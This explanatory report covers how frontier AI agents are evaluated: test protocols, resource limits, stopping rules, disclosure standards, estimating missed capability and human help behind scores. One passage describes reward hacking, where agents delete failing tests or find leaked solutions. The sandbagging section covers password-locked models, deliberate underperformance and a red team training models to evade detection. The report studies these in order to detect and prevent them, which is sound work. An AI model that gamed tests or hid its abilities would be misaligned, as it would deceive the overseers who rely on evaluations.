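METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation tests new models. Staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an open model, they also have to find a company that runs it correctly and won't keep METR's private tasks. They then use the development set to choose a scaffold, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and correct any spurious failures.

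On the test set, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could finish in a day, but often the software breaks or a task needs repair. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores. They also check whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

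Averaging six attempts gives a much steadier score than a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, even with the randomness setting at zero. Averaging six independent runs would reduce a standard deviation of 1.5 points to about 0.6. But repetition can't make up for a lack of suitable tasks, and METR warns that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set.

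AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats each attempt to improve a model's score as an experiment. Its checklist requires researchers to establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into development. It also covers prompts, scaffolds, tools and how to fix obvious failures. AISI admits that some of this work is a craft and treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will change.

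Researchers at AISI also report the techniques that didn't work, which saves colleagues from repeating them. This also makes a low score more informative, because failure after 20 documented attempts to improve the setup is better evidence of a real limit than failure with the first scaffold. The protocol also relates these attempts to the skills and resources of different attackers, because many of them may be unable to use a technique that needs an expert and a large computing budget.

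### Scores that come out too high or too low

Tuning on the test tasks inflates a score, and the network calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, also inflates scores. An agent may look up the answers online, delete a test that its program fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can prevent some of this by cutting off internet access, but that may remove a tool a real user's agent would have.

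Faults in a benchmark often push scores down. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some instructions were too specific, some scoring programs checked too little, and some software had changed since the benchmark's release. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.958. The original version was therefore still useful for comparing agents, but it underestimated what some of them could do.

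Strict answer formats can have the same effect, as they did in the OpenClaw tests. The company running the model can also lower its score, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save memory or by formatting the prompt incorrectly. To catch this, the network recommends comparing early results with the developer's own scores and investigating any large difference.

### Memory and processing power

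When an agent installs software and runs tests, the limits on the computer it uses can affect its score. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting shut down an agent's environment as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources, while the most generous had no cap.

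| Resource limit | Runs that failed because of infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommendation prevented many crashes but hardly affected the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can't account for all of that gain, and the extra memory also let agents use methods that wouldn't otherwise have worked. On one statistics task, some models began by installing several large data analysis packages, which under a tight limit used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch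 and needed far less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the setups match. It also recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the run stops, so that a brief spike in memory use doesn't end the run.

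Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to set its limits. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. After an update, evaluators have to run the models again if the first part of the version number changed, or rescore the old runs if the second part changed. If only the third part changed, the old results still stand.

Tight limits are reasonable for testing which agent is most efficient. To find out what a model could do, evaluators should set the limits high enough that raising them further wouldn't change the results.

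### Stopping early to pay for longer runs

Repeating a task many times with a large token budget quickly becomes expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free program from AISI that stops repeating a task once more attempts would add little information. Evaluators can spend the savings on larger token budgets or harder tasks.

As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval for the success rate, which is a range that contains the true rate with a chosen probability, normally 97%. If the interval runs from θ_L to θ_U, sampling stops when

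θ_U − θ_L < δ,

where δ is the precision the evaluator wants. Setting δ to 0.05 gives an estimate within about 2.5 points either way. Sampling also stops when the interval has almost ceased to narrow. The program applies both rules to single tasks and to groups of tasks, and a group that meets neither rule runs to its full planned length.

Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with δ, so it needs far more evidence to stop.

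Pilditch tested the program in nine settings, each with about 200 questions or writing tasks and ten attempts at each. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts, with an average of 81%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores changed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

Optstop will probably save less on long agent tests, because they start with fewer attempts. METR's whole test, for example, has only about 1,000 runs. In one of the nine settings, GPT-4o answered about half of a set of science questions correctly, and optstop would have stopped after roughly 800 attempts. A simple binomial calculation shows that estimating a 50% success rate to within 2.5 points takes about 1,900 attempts, so the program probably stopped because the interval was no longer narrowing much, not because it had reached the target precision. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that the savings are smaller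 for tests designed with fewer attempts, but that cutting even a few long runs can save a lot of money.

None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger the safeguard for rare successes, though Pilditch tested that safeguard separately. A group's average success rate can be estimated precisely while the rates on its hardest tasks remain uncertain, so evaluators looking for rare successes should put those tasks in a separate group. Evaluators can first try optstop in "shadow mode", which completes every planned run and records where the program would have stopped.

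### How far published tests lag behind

Most published papers don't report enough detail to show whether they followed a procedure like this. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 papers, nearly all published between 2022 and April 2026, and examined 4,766 of them in full. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of the test, or about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models grew by about 4 points a year.

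The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers state when the tests took place. For the others, the auditors assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 points if they took place a year earlier. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the gap was 3.52 points. That figure doesn't depend on assumed dates, but researchers who record their test dates may also take more care to use recent models.

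Delays at journals explain only part of the lag. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that tested language models. By 2026, among publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor's release. Of the journal articles that were out of date in this way when published, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them.

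The setups are even harder to recover than the dates. *Frontier Lag* examined some papers in full, and the table shows how many of them disclosed each item, counting only papers to which the item applied.

| Item | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
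| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

Even so, about half of all the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may have no way of knowing that the researchers tested a small, old model without tools. The audit didn't repeat any of the experiments, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a better model or setup.

### What a report must disclose

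*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the level of AI capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was turned on. Reporting just these three takes about two sentences and would improve most papers. Both the checklist and the US guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* went out for public comment as drafts in 2026.

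The three core items aren't enough for an agent, because they leave out the scaffold and the limits on tokens, time and memory. A usable report needs at least the following items, shown here with invented entries.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and provider, 3–12 November 2026, highest reasoning setting, safeguards off |
| Scaffold | ReAct loop, with a link to the exact code; command line and file editor, no internet |
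| Limits per attempt | 50 million tokens, 8 hours, 16 GB of memory guaranteed and 48 GB at most |
| Elicitation | Nine days of work on 30 separate development tasks; three scaffolds and 14 prompts; no fine-tuning |
| Attempts | Six at each of 170 test tasks, with no human help and no feedback on answers |
| Score | Average success rate of 61%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 67% |
| Problems | 12 runs cheated and count as failures; 20 crashed and ran again; 31 reached the token limit |

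With this information, another team could repeat the test, or raise the token limit and see how many of those 31 runs succeed.

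## How can one estimate the ability that testing has missed?

A genuine success proves that a model can do a task in the tested setup, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because a better prompt, tool or budget might have changed the result. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about prompts. One prompt can show that a model has an ability, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself, but nobody can try every prompt to show that the model lacks it.

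Even within one setup, a few failures are only weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all *n* attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 39% for the six attempts that METR makes at each task.

Researchers have tried to estimate the missed ability by hiding a known ability in a model and seeing which methods find it, converting past improvements into a common unit, forecasting from the best public results, or extending a curve from runs that use less compute.

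### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Normally nobody knows how much ability a test has missed, so there is nothing to check an elicitation method against. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding abilities themselves. They fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The training data had two parts,

*D* = {(*x*, *y*) : *y* from the weak model} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, *y*) : *y* from the strong model},

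where *x* is a problem and *y* an answer. The score with the password shows the full ability, so the researchers could measure how much of it each method recovered without the password. The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. When the task required a long answer, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, in some cases even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers had never locked did little.

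Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem than scarce ones. Answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their full ability, however many answers the researchers used. This matters for the strongest models because there may be no better source of demonstrations than a weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this problem weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

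If nobody can demonstrate a task but software can recognise a correct answer, evaluators can use reinforcement learning to draw out the model's ability. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a one-billion-parameter model that hardly ever found a correct solution, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

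*The Elicitation Game* (2025) later compared methods on models with hidden abilities and also found that fine-tuning worked best. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs, worked poorly.

A planted failure may not closely resemble a natural one. A short round of fine-tuning may hide an ability only superficially. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some tiny models to be locked from the start. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which is still a small number. But a locked model has also practised doing the task well, so the good answers may be unusually easy to bring back.

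Many of the failures that scaffolds repair are also of a different kind. In the shop repair, the model lacked the error message, and demonstrations of good programming would not have told it what was in the price file. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only abilities that some prompt could bring out, not those that tools or further training might add. The experiments are therefore most useful for rejecting elicitation methods. A method that can't recover a planted ability is unlikely to find a natural one, but recovering a planted ability gives no estimate of how much ability a real test has missed.

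### Compute-equivalent gain

One can also estimate missed ability from how much enhancements have improved models in the past. A ten-point gain on a mathematics benchmark may represent a very different improvement from a ten-point gain on a quiz, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert both into a compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. The calculation has four steps.

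1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a quiz without a search tool and 55% with one. Without the tool, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. Gaining 15 points from training compute alone would take 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much compute, so the search tool has a compute-equivalent gain of about 32.

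An evaluator could reverse this calculation. If similar enhancements have typically produced a gain of 20, a model that scores 40% without them should reach about 40 + 10 × log₁₀ 20, or 53%, with them.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published papers and ran no experiments. Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, although the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, they put Toolformer's gain at more than 20, because it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On another set of questions, the gain was more than 7. Toolformer did not significantly improve translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

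The unit is rough because it depends on how much extra training would have helped. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points to the quiz score, the same search tool would have a gain of 1,000. If it added 20 points, the gain would be less than 6. A huge gain may therefore mean only that more training hardly improves that score. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 for one agent scaffold by drawing a line through two data points. On a mathematics benchmark, they estimated a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with voting. They regard some of their estimates as implausibly high.

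Evaluators also cannot safely apply a gain estimated on an old, small model to a new, large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of training compute, because some improvements help more at larger scales. Others may help less. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from prompting a model to reason step by step when they re-estimated them with data from newer models.

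For agents, the calculation is often impossible. No language model can run a program by itself, however much training it has had, so *C*′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead. METR did something similar in a 2024 experiment with GPT-4, using agents throughout to compare the effect of OpenAI's further training with that of switching models.

It is also unclear how to combine several enhancements. Multiplying their gains would quickly produce absurdly large numbers, and Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns. In one of their cases, six successive improvements to AlphaCode, a programming system, produced a combined gain of only about 6.

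Newer estimates are not much more precise. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, examined models trained to reason at length before they answer. It put the gain at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. But these models also write much more text. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length multiplied its output by 10 to 20, and longer reasoning seemed to account for about half of the gain. Epoch AI also had to guess which older model each reasoning model was based on.

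If a model will stay in use for years, the evaluator also needs to know how fast enhancements improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements make models about three times as efficient each year. On the invented quiz, that would add nearly 5 points a year. Eli and Joel, who researched this question for the risk group SaferAI, tried to derive a trend from Davidson and colleagues' figures but concluded that the data were insufficient.

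Estimates for AI methods as a whole are sometimes much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. An evaluator who mistook that for the rate at which enhancements improve an existing model would add almost 18 points a year instead of 5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the rate of progress in post-training as an open problem. Compute-equivalent gain is good evidence that enhancements that take little compute can help as much as a much larger training run, but it is too uncertain to use to correct a particular score.

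### Forecasts with low and high elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made two forecasts for each of two benchmarks, one for agents in a simple scaffold and one for the best agents anyone had built. The difference between the two forecasts estimates how much ability a test with a simple scaffold misses.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%, or 29 points more. That scaffold could use more computing time and instructions written for the benchmark.

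To forecast, the researchers first fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between the replies of two models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score:

rating = *c* · date + *d*, and score = σ(*e* · rating + *f*),

where σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. When they tested this method on past results from six other benchmarks, its typical error for leading models was about 9.5 points. The low forecast used only results from the simple scaffold, and the high forecast also used the best public scores.

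Enough time has passed to check most of these predictions.

| Prediction | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% in January 2026 | 76.8% in February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% in November 2025, 80.8% for a newer model in February 2026 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | January 2028 | 97.0% by September 2026 |
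| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, best agents | March 2026 | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench, best agents | December 2026 | 100% in April 2026 |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly accurate. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports a then-record score of 80.9%, which suggests the January forecast was about 6 points too high. The forecast date for reaching 90% was only about a month early, according to the scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

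The low forecast was much too low. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports the 76.8%, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports the 97.0%. Both scores are for mini-SWE-agent, which isn't the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used. But it is at least as simple, and the maintainers of SWE-bench state that they don't tune it to raise scores.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in this minimal scaffold and 80.9% in Anthropic's own test, a difference of 4 points, whereas the forecasts for January had implied 33. An evaluator who added the 29 points that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gained from a better scaffold to the minimal score would have predicted an impossible 106%. Developers had probably trained the newer models to do without help much of what used to require a better scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that models trained to reason for longer might outpace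 their forecasts.

Some of the latest scores may also overstate ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5–10% of the tasks are faulty, so a score of 97% suggests either that this estimate is too high or that some models were trained on the expected fixes.

On Cybench, a set of security challenges, the January forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because few people had tried to get high scores on it, not because the simple scaffold missed less. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports a perfect score, reached eight months before the date forecast for 90%. Faster progress in the models could also explain the early score. Still, if hardly anyone has worked on the best public scaffold, a small difference between it and a simple one is weak evidence that little ability is missing.

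### Extending a curve from cheaper runs

Long runs are expensive, so an evaluator may want to run short ones and extrapolate. On some cyber tasks, AISI found that scores rose by a steady amount with each doubling of the token budget. If an agent follows that pattern, scoring 38% with 4 million tokens and gaining 4 points per doubling, it should reach 50% with 32 million.

The prediction depends on tasks that the short runs haven't solved. A task that needs 20 million tokens looks the same as an impossible one at every budget tested, so the evaluator can't tell from the short runs whether the line will continue, flatten or steepen. A few long runs on the hardest tasks would be a useful check, even if the evaluator can't afford them for the whole benchmark.

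Extrapolation is especially unreliable near the top of a benchmark. One commenter in *Claude Mythos system card preview* converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, and a rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the estimated horizon for a 50% success rate from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because faulty or ambiguous tasks might keep the highest possible score below 100%. Nobody knew what that ceiling was, and the commenter thought the horizons "could really be anything" without it.

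Evaluators also look for a plateau, the point where a larger budget stops raising the score. The plateau may reflect a limit of the scaffold rather than of the model. In the shop repair, an agent without a tool for reading the price file or running the test could use a billion tokens and still be guessing. The score can also level off because agents leave their budgets unused. In Epoch AI's tests on SWE-bench Verified, hardly any runs reach the token limits unless the agent gets stuck in a loop.

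Epoch AI's scores show that a test setup can hold models back. In February 2026, it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, then retested the most important models, and their scores rose significantly. Because it changed all three at once, the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

Password-locked models are a clearer example of a false plateau, because their full ability is known. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned one on reference answers for code criticism, its score levelled off well below its score with the password, and adding more of the same demonstrations didn't help. When they instead used answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate, it came very close to its full ability.

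Once a score stops rising, the evaluator should change something other than the budget, such as the scaffold, the tools or the demonstrations. If the score rises again, the earlier setup caused the plateau. If several different changes make no difference, the model is more likely to have reached a real limit of its ability, though a setup nobody has thought of might still do better.

### Sandbagging

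These methods mostly assume that the model is trying. If it is sandbagging, extra attempts may all fail for the same reason, and a larger budget only helps it find answers that it then withholds. Its scores could rise smoothly and level off at the ability of a weaker model, and any forecast based on them would be too low.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways hidden underperformance could arise. A model might underperform to pursue a goal of its own, as some have in artificial scenarios. A developer might train a model to deceive evaluators, or might cause the underperformance by accident, for instance through a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge.

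One test for sandbagging comes from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, somebody who knows nothing should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models that were instructed to do badly. The models favoured certain positions in the list instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks option B scores about 25%, the same as one that knows nothing, so the test can't distinguish between them.

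That habit can be a clue if the model still favours the same position after the evaluator shuffles the options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) investigates this, but acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate a weaker one's score and spread of answers.

Another clue to missed ability is that a model fails easy questions while passing hard ones. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's level together, so it can pick out answer patterns that don't fit. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 models and report that it can detect naive sandbagging. Their eight benchmarks measure safety, such as how readily models refuse harmful requests, so it is uncertain how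 well the method would work on tests of ability.

These checks are all difficult because the evaluator doesn't know how well the model could have done. *Propensities Please* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a model is inclined to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. It presents harmless questions that the model has already answered correctly as a stand-in for a test of dangerous abilities. The prompt tells the model that a high score will lead to changes that stop it pursuing its goal, and that it should secretly underperform. The researchers also fine-tune the model on invented documents that support this story. Since the model can answer the questions, a drop in its score reveals underperformance. But because the prompt tells it to underperform, a drop is evidence that it would sandbag under such instructions, not that it has done so on a real test.

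Taylor and colleagues ran the most demanding trial of detection, a game between two teams. A red team fine-tuned five models. Two scored at least 10 percentage points lower on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on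 average.

The red team succeeded partly by training its sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's answers, which made their mistakes look natural. Probes were more useful than reading the answers and correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them.

Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the affected test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. The higher score is still useful to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, whatever had been holding the model back. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

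The demonstrations have to come from tests on which the models are sandbagging. Training on other tests had no useful effect, which agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding about subjects that were never locked. An evaluator who doesn't know where a model is underperforming would therefore need demonstrations for every test that matters.

The evidence is also narrow, because both sandbaggers came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the tests had clear right answers. Passwords may produce underperformance that is unusually easy to undo, and a model that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal might resist the training. The training also requires at least one correct answer, and nobody may have one for the hardest tasks, where missed ability could matter most.

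## What still depends on human help?

People sometimes do part of the work behind an agent's score. They may give hints during a run, split a task into easier steps, write a scaffold for one benchmark or pick the best of several outputs. Without such help, agents now do well on many tasks with a clear goal and a quick way to check the result. They still fall short of professional standards on most open-ended work, and a better scaffold could fix only some of the causes.

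### Human work behind a score

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on the visual games of ARC-AGI-3, about 37 points more than the model scored in the standard scaffold. MindStudio, a software company that analysed the results, explains that OpenAI used an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. If the model works out on its twelfth move that red tiles end the game, it still has that reasoning on the thirteenth. Without the adapter, it may have to work this out again.

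People wrote the adapter, but preserving the model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and a product such as ChatGPT may also preserve reasoning in everyday use. MindStudio objects to OpenAI's chart, which puts the 99.9% beside the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Part of the apparent progress between models may therefore come from the adapter.

A scaffold written for particular games can hide much more help. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents revise their own scaffolds while playing these games, the agents built tools for comparing consecutive frames. If a person had written the same tools in advance, the score might have been the same, but the person would have been the one who worked out that comparing frames was useful. One way to check for such help is to test the scaffold on games its author has never seen.

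Models can also get human advice from their training data. They know a lot about Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game that is nearly ten years old. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra, playing without help, wins 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Researchers at Epoch AI also had models play the sequel, which came out in 2026, and Astra won 35% of runs at its hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, and top human players win about 95% of runs in the sequel, compared with 85% in the original. Even so, Astra came closer to their win rate in the sequel, which it knew less about. Advice in the training data is therefore unlikely to explain most of its success.

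Human help during a run can change what a success shows. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If a person gave an agent those steps one at a time, a success would show that the agent could carry out each step, but not that it could plan the attack.

A person can also improve the results by choosing among them. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers, sent three manuscripts to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Zochi, a similar system, had a paper accepted at a leading conference, but people helped prepare the manuscript, review it and answer the referees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases and points out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Referees are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a major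 AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

### Counting the help

Evaluators could describe human help by its kind, timing and amount. The table sorts it by kind and timing, with an example of each combination.

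| What people supply | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Choose a question worth answering | Replace the question when it proves too hard | Decide which of several results answers it |
| Information | Collect the relevant files | Explain an old file format | Add a fact that the report left out |
| Method | Write a scaffold for one benchmark | Suggest a different approach | Rewrite a faulty part |
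| Judgement | Write the tests that define success | Tell the agent that its answer is wrong | Pick the best of ten outputs |
| Action | Create an account for the agent | Solve a CAPTCHA | Send the work to the client |

Timing alone isn't enough to measure how much an agent depends on people, because most of their help can come before the run. An agent that follows an expert's detailed plan may need no help during the run, but it hasn't shown that it can plan.

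The simplest measure of amount is the time people spend per task,

*H* = *B* / *N* + *D* + *A*,

where *B* is the time spent on preparation, *N* is the number of tasks that the preparation serves, and *D* and *A* are the time spent on each task during and after the run. Suppose an engineer takes 30 hours to write a scaffold for a benchmark of 60 tasks, gives five minutes of hints per task and spends ten minutes choosing the best output. The help comes to 30 + 5 + 10, or 45 minutes per task. If a skilled person could do each task in an hour, the agent saves only 15 minutes. If the same scaffold serves 6,000 tasks, its share falls to 18 seconds, and the agent saves almost 45 minutes.

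The time a person spends helping is a poor measure of how much the help contributed. Telling an agent which line contains the bug takes five seconds and may solve most of the problem. A reviewer might spend a day choosing among ten reports, but that choice adds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Evaluators can measure the contribution better by repeating the runs without the help and reporting how far the score falls, as AISI did for feedback on answers. If that is too expensive, they can at least publish a log of every intervention so that readers can judge for themselves.

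### Two results in mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute.

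In most of these runs, people gave the agent no help after the first prompt. They still chose the problems, many of which other mathematicians had spent years making precise. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. Nobody could work out that rate from the manuscripts alone.

Checking the results also took some human work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. A proof checker can do much of this work, but only about 45% of the papers came with proof code it could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

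An expert helped Claude during its work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So the expert supplied the goal and part of the method, mostly early on. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's judgement or Claude's.

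The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence of what a model does without help. To find out how much the guidance mattered, somebody would have to give Claude the same problem and computing budget but no guidance.

### Professional work without help

Most jobs don't come with a precise question and a proof checker. To test agents on ordinary office work, researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own organisation, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

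*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. That doesn't mean they did 65% of the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The researchers had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

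A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index of benchmarks. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Two of the Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

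The Remote Labor Index gives a similar result for freelance work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects where human judges consider the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Decoder, a news site, reports that agents reached 16%, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. They failed on the rest despite having up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work like a demanding client.

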